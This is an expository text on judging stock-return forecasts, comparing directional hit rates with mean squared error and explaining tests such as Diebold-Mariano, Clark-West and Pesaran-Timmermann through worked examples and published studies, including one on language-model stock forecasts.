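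The chance of a rise can change from month to month even when the expected return does not. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006) show this in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*. Suppose next month's excess return follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The return is positive when it is no more than μ/σ standard deviations below its mean, so

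chance of a rise = Φ(μ/σ)

Suppose μ is 0.5% every month, so no forecast of the mean can improve on 0.5%. Volatility is still forecastable, because turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months. The chance of a rise is Φ(0.167), or 56.6%, in a calm month with σ = 3%, but only Φ(0.0625), or 52.5%, in a turbulent month with σ = 8%. Both distributions have the same mean, but more of the wider one lies below zero.

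The result depends on a nonzero mean, because if μ is zero, half the curve lies above zero whatever its width. Christoffersen and Diebold expect the effect to be hard to find in daily returns because their mean is tiny. For the daily equivalents of the two months above, the chances of a positive return are 51.5% and 50.5%, a gap of one percentage point instead of four. They also expect little effect at horizons of a year or more, because volatility is difficult to forecast that far ahead, so the effect should be easiest to find at intermediate horizons, measured in months.

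Knowing next month's volatility does not improve a forecaster's results on either of the usual scores. The mean return is 0.5% in both calm and volatile months, so the best forecast for squared error is the same in both. Volatility does affect the chance of a rise, so it gives the forecaster real information about direction. But as long as the mean is positive and the distribution of returns is symmetric, that chance stays above 50% however high volatility is. The best call for the hit rate is therefore "up" every month, which gives the forecaster the same hit rate as the always-up rule.

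Balanced accuracy can rise when a forecast distinguishes calm months from turbulent ones, even if its hit rate falls. If the two are equally common, the market rises in 54.6% of months, so always predicting "up" has a hit rate of 54.6% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Predicting "up" in calm months and "down" in turbulent ones scores 52.1% on both measures.

Measuring direction relative to the mean return, rather than zero, removes the effect of volatility on the predictability of direction. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, study the chance that a return exceeds any chosen threshold c. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this chance is Φ((μ − c)/σ), which is 50% at every level of volatility when c equals μ. Only changes in the mean or skewness can then make direction predictable. This threshold suits a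 forecaster testing whether the expected premium moves, since volatility cannot produce a false positive, but zero is better for one who cares about the chance of losing money relative to Treasury bills.

Hong and Chung's tests on five daily US stock indices fit this account. Past volatility helped to predict whether a return would be large, in either direction, but not whether the excess return would be positive. Past returns and their signs did help to predict whether the excess return would be positive, so Hong and Chung conclude that volatility cannot explain all the predictability they found.

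### Scoring probabilities instead of calls

A forecaster can instead state the probability of a rise. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. After a forecast of 56.6%, a rise scores (1 − 0.566)² = 0.188 and a fall scores 0.566² = 0.320. The log score, or cross-entropy, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes more severely. Lower is better for both scores, and stating the true probability minimises the expected value of each, for the same reason that the conditional mean minimises squared error.

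Both scores pick up knowledge of volatility, but the reward is small. In the example with equally common calm and turbulent months:

| Forecast | Hit rate | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6% every month | 54.6% | 0.2479 | 0.6890 |
| 56.6% in calm months, 52.5% in turbulent ones | 54.6% | 0.2475 | 0.6881 |

The improvement in the Brier score is less than 0.2% of its value. Detecting it would take a long record, even though the forecaster in this example knows the exact probabilities.

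He, Lyu and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, use the approach on individual US stocks. They estimate the probability that a stock will beat the market over the next month from 94 company characteristics, and test eight models on the years 1987 to 2020. On average, only 46.4% of stocks beat the market in a month, partly because a few big winners pull the market's return above that of the typical stock. The naive rule of always predicting underperformance is therefore right about 53.6% of the time, compared with about 54% for the models.

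Their logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the characteristics into a probability, correctly classified 83.7% of the stocks that underperformed the market but only 19.1% of those that beat it. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 51.4%. The model's log score was 0.689, while a constant forecast of 46.4% would have scored about 0.691.

The edge looks negligible by any of these measures, but it produced portfolios with annual Sharpe ratios between 1.27 and 1.51 when He and colleagues sorted stocks by predicted probability, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short, with an adjustment for volatility. A hit rate only takes into account which side of 50% each probability falls on, and most of these fell on the same side, while the ranking also used the differences between them. However, ranking stocks against one another is easier than timing the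 market as a whole.

### Recent evidence on sign forecasts

Economists have usually modelled the direction of the overall market with logit or probit regressions, which use a predictor to estimate the probability of a rise. Nyberg (2011), in *Forecasting the direction of the US stock market*, found that the sign of monthly US excess returns was predictable in-sample once the model included a recession forecast. Nyberg and Pönkä (2015), in *International Sign Predictability of Stock Returns*, extended the method to ten other markets and reported that a model linking each market to the United States gave better forecasts than competing models, both in-sample and out-of-sample.

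Lindenau and Demetrescu (2025), in *(When) Do persistent predictors predict stock returns directionally?*, show that standard tests of directional predictability can mislead when a predictor moves slowly and its unexpected changes are correlated with returns. The dividend-price ratio is one example, because it drops whenever prices jump. In their simulations with such predictors, a logit-based test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate falsely found predictability 15% to 55% of the time.

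They then applied a corrected test to the sign of the monthly equity premium from December 1926 to December 2023, using 14 predictors from an updated version of Welch and Goyal's data. Over the whole period, only the Treasury bill rate, the long-term government bond yield and inflation were significant at the 5% level. In rolling 34-year windows, the dividend yield, the share of earnings paid out as dividends, net share issuance and the gap between long and short interest rates were also significant, but mostly between 1940 and 1980. After 1990 only inflation remained significant in these windows, and it stopped being significant soon after 2010.

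These are in-sample tests, so they give no hit rates. Even a statistically significant predictor may not improve the hit rate. If it moves the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the relationship is real, but the best forecast is still "up" every month.

Language models show the opposite problem, with high hit rates that the base rate does not explain. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models historical prices and news for S&P 500 stocks and asked for the return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. On 396 test tasks with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 got the direction right 78% to 82% of the time. The always-up rule would have scored only 51%, the share of returns that were positive.

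The models were nevertheless too optimistic, predicting gains in 69% to 70% of tasks. GPT-5.6 was wrong in 21.8% of tasks and predicted gains 18 percentage points more often than they occurred. If it never forecast exactly zero, it therefore wrongly predicted gains in about 20% of tasks and missed them in about 2%, which means it correctly predicted roughly 96% of the rises and 59% of the falls.

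The high hit rates are largely due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the move that later occurred, which removed many cases where sensible evidence pointed the wrong way. All three models were also released after most of the decision dates, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. Their scores fell sharply in the later test periods, while those of a simple momentum rule, which extrapolates recent price trends, stayed steady.

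For the last period, March to June 2026, the researchers also ran all 412 candidate tasks, of which only 130 had passed the screen. They scored direction and size together on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 fell from 38.6 on the screened tasks to 26.6 on the full set, and Claude Fable 5 fell from 36.2 to 25.3. A 30-billion-parameter model the team had trained for the purpose fell from 54.2 to 35.2 but stayed first. The momentum rule scored 28.3 on the full set, ahead of all three general-purpose models.

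## How the two scores are related and why they can rank forecasts differently

Suppose the market's excess return is +1% in each of four months and −9% in the fifth. Each of three forecasters repeats one number every month, and a fourth always forecasts zero.

| Forecast | Hit rate | MSFE | R² against zero | Result of following the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always +1% | 80% | 20 | −17.6% | −5 points |
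| B: always −1% | 20% | 16 | +5.9% | +5 points |
| C: always −3% | 20% | 20 | −17.6% | +5 points |
| Zero | no call | 17 | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up the returns of someone who holds the market after a positive forecast and bets against it after a negative one.

A predicts the right direction in four months out of five but still loses money, because its one miss is the −9% month. The hit rate counts that miss the same as missing a 1% move. B is right only in the −9% month, but it has the lowest MSFE and gains 5 points. C predicts the same directions as B and earns the same return, but its forecasts are too large, which raises its MSFE to A's level. Following A loses 5 points and following C gains 5, even though their MSFEs are equal.

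A model's reduction in MSFE, compared with a forecast of zero, has two parts:

reduction = 2 × average of (r × f) − average of f²

The first part is positive when forecasts and returns tend to have the same sign, with large moves counting for more. The second part depends only on the size of the forecasts and is subtracted whether the calls are right or wrong. The reduction is 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3 for A, 2 × 1 − 1 = +1 for B, and 2 × 3 − 9 = −3 for C. A's reduction is negative because its calls go the wrong way on balance, while C's is negative only because its forecasts are too large.

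Multiplying every forecast by a positive number c leaves the hit rate unchanged but multiplies the first part by c and the second by c². If c = 1 is the best scale, the R² at scale c is 2c − c² times the best possible R². At half the best scale, the R² is 75% of the best possible. At twice the best scale, the forecasts do only as well as a forecast of zero, and beyond that they do worse, as C's do because they are three times too large.

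*Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a teaching example from the Economics Network, gives an extreme case. It compares two forecasts of an artificial series with 100 observations, one with an MSFE of 11.2 and the other with an MSFE of 44,558. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic compares a forecast's hit rate with the rate expected if predicted and actual directions were unrelated. The statistic is 0.75 for the forecast with the lower MSFE, which is well within the range of chance. For the other forecast it is 10.05, the maximum for 100 observations, which means that forecast predicted every direction correctly.

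### The R² that a hit rate implies

In *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, Zhang (2026) derives the R² that corresponds to a given hit rate when the forecasts have the best possible scale and the benchmark is a forecast of zero.

Zhang splits each return into a sign and a size. The size is σ|z|, where σ is the volatility known in advance and z is a random shock. The main assumption is that the forecaster calls the sign correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the move. The return then goes the forecaster's way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p, so its conditional mean is

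f = (sign of the call) × (2p − 1) × σ × E|z|

where E|z| is the average size of the shock. The conditional mean is the best forecast under squared error, and its errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves. The R² against zero is therefore the average squared forecast divided by the average squared return:

R² = κ(2p − 1)², where κ = E[σ²] × (E|z|)² / E[r²]

The constant κ depends on the shape of the return distribution. If the shocks are normally distributed, κ is 2/π, or about 0.64. Extreme moves lower κ because they raise the average squared return more than the average absolute return. Zhang estimates κ at 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

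| Hit rate | S&P 500 (κ = 0.55) | Dow (κ = 0.48) | Bell curve (κ = 0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| 55% | 0.55% | 0.48% | 0.64% |
| 60% | 2.20% | 1.92% | 2.56% |

Under Zhang's assumptions, forecasts with a hit rate of 55% can have an R² of only 0.55%, which makes them look much less useful. Even a forecaster who called every direction correctly would have an R² of only 55% on the S&P 500, because the sizes of the moves would still be uncertain.

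With so little R² available, small mistakes are enough to make it negative. Zhang shows this in a simulation that combines real returns with artificial forecasts. The daily returns come from an S&P 500 series that starts in 1789, long before the index existed, and a Dow series that starts in 1896. Both end in January 2026. Zhang uses the first 80% of each series for estimation and the last 20% for testing. Each forecast is a directional call multiplied by a volatility forecast and a scale factor. Zhang generates the calls at 20 levels of accuracy between 50% and 100%, with 100 repetitions at each level.

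With the best-fitting scale, the results follow the formula on average, but some R² values are negative at modest hit rates because the correct calls happened to fall in calm periods. Negative values are much more common with a second, fixed scale, which makes the forecast moves as large on average as the actual moves. Under Zhang's assumptions, the expected R² with this scale is κ(4p − 3), which is positive only when the hit rate p is above 75%. At a hit rate of 55%, it is about −44% for the S&P 500. A forecaster who is right slightly more often than wrong and predicts moves of realistic size should therefore expect a very poor MSFE.

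In a third set, Zhang makes the forecasts three times as large when the predicted direction is correct as when it is wrong. Their R² is far above the value the formula gives. By a calculation like the earlier one, it should be about 11% on the S&P 500 even at a hit rate of 50%. Nobody could issue such forecasts without knowing the outcome, but they show that Zhang's conclusion that directional accuracy constrains R² depends on an assumption. It assumes that the predicted direction is no more likely to be correct for large moves or large forecasts than for small ones.

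### When confidence varies

The formula also assumes that p is the same in every period. Suppose instead that a forecaster has a 50% chance of being right in half the months and a 60% chance in the other half. The hit rate is still 55%, but the average of (2p − 1)² is 0.02 instead of 0.01. If the forecaster knows which months are better and makes larger forecasts in them, the R² for the S&P 500 doubles to 1.1%.

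When confidence varies, κ(2p − 1)² is a lower bound, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The highest possible value is κ(2p − 1), or 5.5% at a hit rate of 55%. A forecaster reaches that 5.5% only by being certain in one month out of ten and guessing in the other nine.

The lower bound holds only if confidence is unrelated to volatility. If returns have a standard deviation of 3% in the months with a 60% chance and 8% in the others, the R² is about half of what the formula gives, because the forecaster's skill is concentrated in months that contribute little to squared error.

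The assumption that correct calls are unrelated to the size of the move is harder to defend. Suppose the expected monthly return is 0.5% and returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5%. Among months when the market moves 1 point in either direction, 51% are rises, compared with 62% among months when it moves 10 points. A forecaster who says "up" is therefore right more often about the large moves. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* allows for this link by modelling the sign of the return conditional on its size.

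### Forecasts and returns that follow a bell curve

If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, both averaging zero, the hit rate depends only on their correlation ρ. Wildi (2026), in *Sign Accuracy, Mean-Squared Error and the Rate of Zero Crossings*, studies this connection for forecasts of economic time series. The relation is

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If two independent standard normal variables are the coordinates of a point in a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The return is the point's position along one axis, and the forecast is its position along another, at an angle to the first whose cosine is ρ. The two have opposite signs when the point falls in either of two wedges, each with that angle, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The signs therefore match with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

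When a forecast is scaled to minimize mean squared error, its R² equals the squared correlation, ρ². An R² of 0.5% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.071 and a hit rate of 52.3%. The hit rate rises to 53.2% at an R² of 1% and 57.2% at an R² of 5%.

Zhang's formula gives an R² of only 0.13% for a hit rate of 52.3%, about a quarter of the value here. The gap arises partly because jointly normal forecasts vary in size, and so in confidence, but mostly because they are more likely to get the direction right when the move is large. The same hit rate can therefore go with quite different values of R², even for forecasts with the best scale. Which formula is closer for actual returns depends on whether forecasters do better on large moves, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

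In the bell-curve case, a higher correlation raises both the hit rate and the best possible R², so the two scores rank forecasts with the right scale in the same order. *Zero Crossings on the Accuracy-Smoothness Frontier* (2026) likewise states that, under normality, it makes no difference whether a forecaster optimises squared error, correlation or sign accuracy. Wildi points out that correlations and signs do not depend on the forecast's scale, which the forecaster can adjust afterwards with a regression. The equivalence fails in the five-month example because C has the wrong scale and one extreme loss makes the returns lopsided.

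### When every forecast is positive

Stock returns also violate the zero-mean assumption. If one model's monthly forecasts range from 0.1% to 0.9% and another's stay at 0.5%, both predict a rise every month. Both therefore have the same hit rate as the always-up rule, and only MSFE can distinguish between them.

A model that sometimes predicts a fall may gain almost nothing in hit rate either. With Campbell and Thompson's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 and normally distributed forecasts from a predictor with a true R² of 0.5% against the historical mean, only about 6% of the forecasts are negative. Most of those are so close to zero that the chance of a fall is barely above 50%. The predictor therefore raises the expected hit rate by only about 0.16 percentage points, or one extra correct call in more than 50 years. If the mean return were zero, the same predictor would raise the hit rate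 from 50% to 52.3%. The hit rate is therefore a poor way to find a weak predictor of the equity premium.

### Which score fits which target

Gneiting calls a score consistent for a target, such as the mean, if reporting that target minimises the expected score whatever the distribution of outcomes. In symbols, with target t, any other forecast x and outcome Y,

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

If the five returns in the opening example are equally likely outcomes for next month, their mean is −1% and their median is +1%:

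| Target | Score consistent with it | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | −1% |
| Median | Absolute error | +1% |
| More likely direction | Hit rate | Any positive number |

B is then the best possible forecast of the mean, and A is the best possible forecast of the median. A's mean absolute error is 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 for B, and no forecast could have a higher expected hit rate than A.

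Forecasting the median return maximises the expected hit rate, because the return is more likely to fall on the median's side of zero. Any other forecast with the same sign does equally well, so a forecaster cannot use the hit rate to decide how large a forecast should be.

Squared error is not the only score consistent with the mean. Any function of the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

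will do, where φ is convex (it curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that all these functions are weighted combinations of simple scores, each tied to one threshold θ. A forecast incurs a cost at θ only if it falls on one side of the threshold and the outcome on the other. For the mean, the cost is the distance from the outcome to the threshold. For the median it is a fixed amount.

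At a threshold of zero, the median's simple score is half the miss rate, so it ranks forecasts as the hit rate does. The mean's simple score at zero also counts misses, but weights each by the size of the return. In the opening example, this score averages 9/5 = 1.8 points for A and 4/5 = 0.8 points for B and C, which ranks them in the same order as the gains and losses from following their signs. Squared error weights every threshold equally, so it also includes many that an investor choosing between stocks and bills would never use.

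This explains why A and C tie. At a threshold of −2%, A's cost is 1.4 points and C's is 2.4. An investor who would lose 2% by leaving the market should stay in, since the mean return is −1%, and only A's forecast leads to that decision. At a threshold of zero the investor should leave, and only C's forecast leads to that decision. A has the lower cost between −3% and −1%, C has the lower cost between −1% and +1%, and the differences cancel exactly over all thresholds. B's cost is never higher than A's or C's, so B ranks first under every score that is consistent for the mean.

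Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecast's average cost at every threshold, in a Murphy diagram, to see whether one forecast is better throughout. They cite a 2014 theorem by Holzmann and Eulert showing that if two forecasters make ideal use of their information, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster has the lower expected score under every consistent score. Real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, so the ranking can depend on the score even when everyone agrees on the target.

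### The same hit rate with different errors

*Forecasting Stock Price Changes* (Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero, 2006) uses both kinds of score to re-examine Goyal and Welch's negative conclusion about the equity premium. This working paper for FEDEA, a Spanish research foundation, uses monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 from 1953 to 2002 and 11 predictors, including the dividend yield and the gap between long and short interest rates. Each forecast comes from a rolling window of 180 months, which leaves 416 months for the test.

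They estimated regressions with every combination of the 11 predictors, 2,048 in all. Some forecasts combine all the regressions, while others come from a single regression chosen each month by a statistical criterion. In squared percentage points, the results were:

| Forecast | MSFE | Hit rate | Rises called correctly | Falls called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all regressions | 20.2 | 60.8% | 84.7% | 25.6% |
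| Average of all regressions | 20.3 | 59.6% | 83.1% | 25.0% |
| Historical mean | 20.7 | 59.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Chosen by Schwarz criterion | 21.1 | 57.5% | 69.0% | 40.5% |
| Chosen by adjusted R² | 21.5 | 59.6% | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| Chosen by Akaike criterion | 22.1 | 57.9% | 66.9% | 44.6% |
| Chosen by posterior information criterion | 22.6 | 59.6% | 69.0% | 45.8% |

Four of these forecasts have exactly the same hit rate, 59.6%, although their MSFEs range from 20.3 to 22.6 and the directions they predicted are very different. The historical mean predicted a rise every month. The regression chosen by the posterior information criterion correctly predicted nearly half the falls but missed three in ten rises, which left it with the same hit rate as the historical mean.

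That regression also has the highest MSFE and the highest Pesaran-Timmermann statistic, 3.07. Its forecasts resemble C's. They moved with returns, but when Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero regressed the errors on the forecasts, the slope was −0.68, so an extra percentage point in the forecast went with only about a third of a point in the return. The forecasts were also too low by an average of about 0.6 points a month.

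Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero nevertheless conclude that none of these forecasts can time the market. They compared the forecasts with 5,000 sets of random coin tosses and found that coin tosses could predict falls as successfully. Their conclusion seems too harsh on the regression chosen by the posterior information criterion. Coin tosses that correctly predict 46% of falls should also predict about half the rises, but this regression predicted 69% of them. Its Pesaran-Timmermann statistic was above 2.40, the 99th percentile for the coin tosses.

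They are also too generous to their models when they blame the failure to beat the historical mean on the large share of months with a positive premium in the test. Most of the models did have lower squared errors than the historical mean in months when the premium was negative, but a forecaster with no skill would also achieve this by predicting lower returns.

Looking back over all the combinations, they found one with an MSFE of 20.0, but none was significantly better than the historical mean. The best combination for predicting direction had a balanced accuracy of 59.4%. When they replaced the predictors with random numbers and repeated the search ten times, the best result was 55.3%. They conclude that the market's direction is predictable but its return is not. The evidence for this is mixed. Of the 2,048 combinations, 21 beat the coin tosses at the 1% level, almost exactly the number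 expected by chance, but 287 beat them at the 5% level, compared with about 100 expected by chance. An investor in 1968 also would not have known which combination to pick.

### Disagreements in recent model comparisons

In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) forecast daily excess returns on US stocks from 2001 to 2023, and the two scores rank two of their models in opposite order. They trained a version of Chronos, a forecasting model originally developed for many kinds of time series, from scratch on financial data. Given the previous 512 trading days, it predicted the direction correctly slightly more often than CatBoost, a method based on decision trees (51.36% compared with 51.16%). But CatBoost had the higher R² against a forecast of zero, at −0.03% compared with −0.59% for Chronos.

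With a κ of about 0.5, Zhang's formula gives a best possible R² of only 0.04% for a hit rate of 51.36%. Chronos could therefore predict direction slightly better than CatBoost and still have a much worse R² because its forecasts vary too much. The hit rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence that Chronos is better at direction.

A linear regression in the same study did better on direction than either, with a hit rate above 51.8%, but its R² was lower than that of the tree-based methods. One possible reason is that Rahimikia and colleagues estimated it with the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square and large ones in proportion to their size. This moves the forecasts from the mean, which is the right target for R², toward the median, which is the right target for direction.

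The two scores disagree much more strikingly in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026), which tested nine kinds of neural network on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four stock indices. Of the 918 runs, 270 were for tuning and 648 were for the final comparison, in which each network forecast the next 4 or 24 hourly prices with three random seeds.

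The root mean squared error produced a clear ranking of the networks. A convolutional network called ModernTCN had the lowest error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon, and 33 of the 36 pairwise differences between networks were statistically significant. The hit rates were all too close to 50% to give a meaningful ranking. The average was 50.08%, and the averages for each network, asset class and horizon all lay between 49.6% and 50.9%. TimesNet, which came seventh on squared error, had the highest average hit rate, at 50.2%.

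The networks forecast price levels, not returns, which probably explains most of the contrast. A price changes little in an hour, so a network can achieve a low error by forecasting a value near the latest price, even if its forecasts contain no information about the next move. None of the nine competitors was a no-change forecast, so the ranking does not show whether even ModernTCN could beat one.

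The way the errors grew suggests that the best networks' forecasts were close to a no-change forecast. If prices follow a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last, the average squared error of a no-change forecast is proportional to 2.5 over the next 4 hours and 12.5 over the next 24, so its root mean squared error grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. For bitcoin, the euro-dollar rate and the Dow, the errors of ModernTCN and the runner-up, PatchTST, grew by factors of 2.21 to 2.25.

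Saidd also scores direction from one forecast hour to the next, not from the latest known price. If a network's forecasts are nearly flat, the signs of these small steps are mostly noise, so the hit rate should be near 50%. Saidd suggests that the result may arise because hourly direction is unpredictable or because training on squared error pulled the forecasts toward the mean. But shrinking a forecast change toward zero does not alter its sign, so the second explanation works only if the remaining signal was too small for the networks to learn.

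## How much data it takes to tell skill from luck

A gap of 0.2 points in hit rate, or half a percent of squared error, can easily come from chance, so researchers use a significance test. They assume that the forecaster has no skill (the null hypothesis), work out how much the score would then vary from sample to sample, and reject the assumption if a score at least as good as the actual one would be rare. In a 5% test, 5% of forecasters without skill pass. The test's power is the chance that a forecaster with a given amount of skill passes. If the statistic follows a standard bell curve and only good scores count as evidence of skill, the threshold for a 5% test is 1.645.

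### Testing the difference in squared errors

Diebold and Mariano proposed the usual test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's:

d(t) = (r(t) − m(t))² − (r(t) − f(t))²

The statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error. For one-period forecasts, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of forecasts.

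In the invented four-month example with an out-of-sample R² of 14.4%, the differences are 3.25, 2.01, −1.36 and 0.29. Their average is 1.05, with a standard error of 1.01, so the statistic is 1.04. With only four observations, it would have to exceed 2.35 to be significant at the 5% level, so even this very large R² could easily be luck.

The method also works for absolute errors and other loss measures, and it allows for errors that are skewed or correlated over time. It is less reliable when the models are nested, meaning that the benchmark is a special case of the model being tested. For example, the historical mean is the predictive regression with a slope of zero. If the true slope is zero, the two forecasts become more alike as the estimation data grow. The differences in squared error and their standard error then both shrink toward zero, and their ratio does not follow a bell curve.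 The differences also tend to be negative, because estimating a useless slope adds noise.

Clark and West show the effect in simulations modelled on monthly S&P 500 returns and the dividend-price ratio, with the simulated ratio given no predictive power. With 120 months of data for the first forecast and 720 forecasts, the regression's MSFE averaged 0.24 higher than the benchmark's, or 1.3% of the variance of returns. In the median of 48 simulated set-ups, a useless predictor passed the plain test at the 10% level only 0.8% of the time.

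Useful predictors rarely pass the plain test either. When Clark and West gave the ratio some predictive content, the plain test detected it in 3.1% of simulations with 360 forecasts, and their corrected test detected it in 19%. They put the true R² at about 5%, but the slope and variances they list imply about 0.17%, which would explain why even the corrected test has so little power.

McCracken's MSE-F statistic keeps the plain difference but divides it by the model's MSFE:

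MSE-F = n × (benchmark's MSFE − model's MSFE) / model's MSFE = n × R² / (1 − R²)

For a given number of forecasts, MSE-F depends only on the out-of-sample R². If the true slope is zero, estimating it from t months of data raises a forecast's expected squared error by about 1/t of the return variance. With an expanding window, these losses add up to an average MSE-F of roughly −ln(1 + n/T), where n is the number of forecasts and T is the number of months of data used for the first one. This average is about −0.69 when n equals T. McCracken's thresholds account for this downward shift and depend on n/T and the number of extra predictors.

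*A graphical procedure for equity premium and stock return prediction* (Kellard and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares a new test with MSE-F and with the Diebold-Mariano statistic, using McCracken's thresholds for the latter. The new test uses the share of the evaluation period in which the model's cumulative squared error is below the historical mean's. When the evaluation period is as long as the estimation period, a model with a useless predictor is ahead about 27% of the time on average. A model has to be ahead 90.7% of the time to pass at the 5% level, so being ahead for most of the period is weak evidence of skill.

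MSE-F generally had the highest power of the three tests. In samples of 80 observations (80 years of annual data), all three had false-positive rates of 6.5% to 10.9%, instead of the intended 5%, when shocks to a useless predictor were strongly correlated with returns. With 1,600 observations and normally distributed errors, the rates were between 4.7% and 6.3%.

### What the Clark-West test measures

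Clark and West correct the squared errors themselves. From the model's squared error they subtract the squared gap between the two forecasts, which is where the noise from estimating the slope appears:

CW(t) = (r − m)² − [(r − f)² − (m − f)²]

The researcher averages CW(t), divides by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645. The formula simplifies to

CW(t) = 2 × (r − m) × (f − m)

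This is positive when the return and the model's forecast fall on the same side of the historical mean. In the four-month example:

| Month | r − m | f − m | Plain difference | Squared gap | CW(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −0.3 | 2.01 | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −1.36 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.18 |

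If the predictor is worthless, the benchmark's error is unrelated to the model's departures from the benchmark, and CW(t) should average about zero. The test statistic still does not exactly follow a bell curve. Clark and West use 400 sets of simulated thresholds to justify the 1.645 cutoff, and say they have no formal proof. In their simulations, the median false-positive rate of the 5% test was 4.1%. Pincheira has since proposed a modified version, "Wild Clark and West", that follows a bell curve in large samples.

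The test shows whether the predictor carries any information about returns, not whether the model's forecasts were more accurate than the historical mean. Tripling every value of f − m triples both the average of CW(t) and its standard error, so exaggerating the forecasts in this way leaves the statistic unchanged. In the earlier example with five monthly returns, always forecasting −1% and always forecasting −3% have the same Clark-West statistic against a benchmark of zero, although their R² values are +5.9% and −17.6%.

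A predictor can therefore pass the Clark-West test with a negative out-of-sample R². In *Are financial returns really predictable out-of-sample?*, Liu, Bu and colleagues forecast monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 from 1967 to 2012. The Treasury bill rate had an R² of −0.96% and a p-value of 4.3%.

A forecaster in that position could do better by making smaller departures from the mean. Multiplying the departures by c changes the average gain in squared error to c × average of CW(t) − c² × average squared gap. A positive Clark-West average therefore means that some small enough c would have beaten the benchmark. In Clark and West's example, the dividend-price ratio forecasts monthly S&P 500 returns from 1964 to 2004. With an expanding window, the MSFE was 19.14, against 18.91 for the mean, an R² of −1.2%. The average squared gap was about 0.68, so CW(t) averaged about 0.45. Shrinking the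 departures to a third would have raised the R² to about +0.4%, but a forecaster in 1964 could not have known that a third was the right fraction.

The Clark-West statistic in that example was 1.17. That is below the usual 10% threshold of 1.28 but above the more exact threshold from simulated tables, so Clark and West count it as some evidence that returns are predictable.

The null hypothesis in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* is that the predictor improves forecasts only enough to offset the error from estimating its slope. For a single predictor, this raises the 10% threshold for the slope's absolute t-statistic from 1.64 to about 2.3.

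### Testing the hit rate

The binomial test treats each call as a coin toss. With a hit rate of h over n periods, the statistic is

z = (2h − 1) × √n

*The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) uses this formula to test for persistence in the direction of returns, alongside a statistic that also reflects their size. The coin toss is the wrong comparison for forecasts of the market. In Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero's test, the historical mean predicted a rise in all 416 months and was right 59.6% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, that gives a z of 3.9, which would look like overwhelming evidence of skill even though the forecast never changed.

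Replacing 50% with the base rate is fair to the always-up rule but too harsh on a forecaster who sometimes predicts a fall. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, compare the hit rate with what an unskilled forecaster who says "up" equally often would expect. As before, that rate is h* = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p is the base rate and q the share of up calls. The test statistic is

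PT = (h − h*) / [2 × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × (n − 1)) / n]

The invented record of 100 yearly forecasts had 58 up calls and 62 rises. The table shows the actual counts, with the counts expected from an unskilled forecaster in brackets:

| | Market rose | Market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast up | 40 (36.0) | 18 (22.0) |
| Forecast down | 22 (26.0) | 20 (16.0) |

The forecaster's 60% hit rate is 8.1 percentage points above the expected 51.9%. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a PT statistic of 0.0808/0.0477 = 1.69, just enough to pass at the 5% level. The binomial test gives a higher z of 2.0.

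PT is also the Matthews correlation multiplied by n/√(n − 1). A perfect record over 100 periods therefore scores 100/√99, or 10.05, as in Cook's teaching example for the Economics Network. The always-up rule has no PT score because the denominator is zero. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* notes that the statistic is undefined whenever all the forecasts have the same sign.

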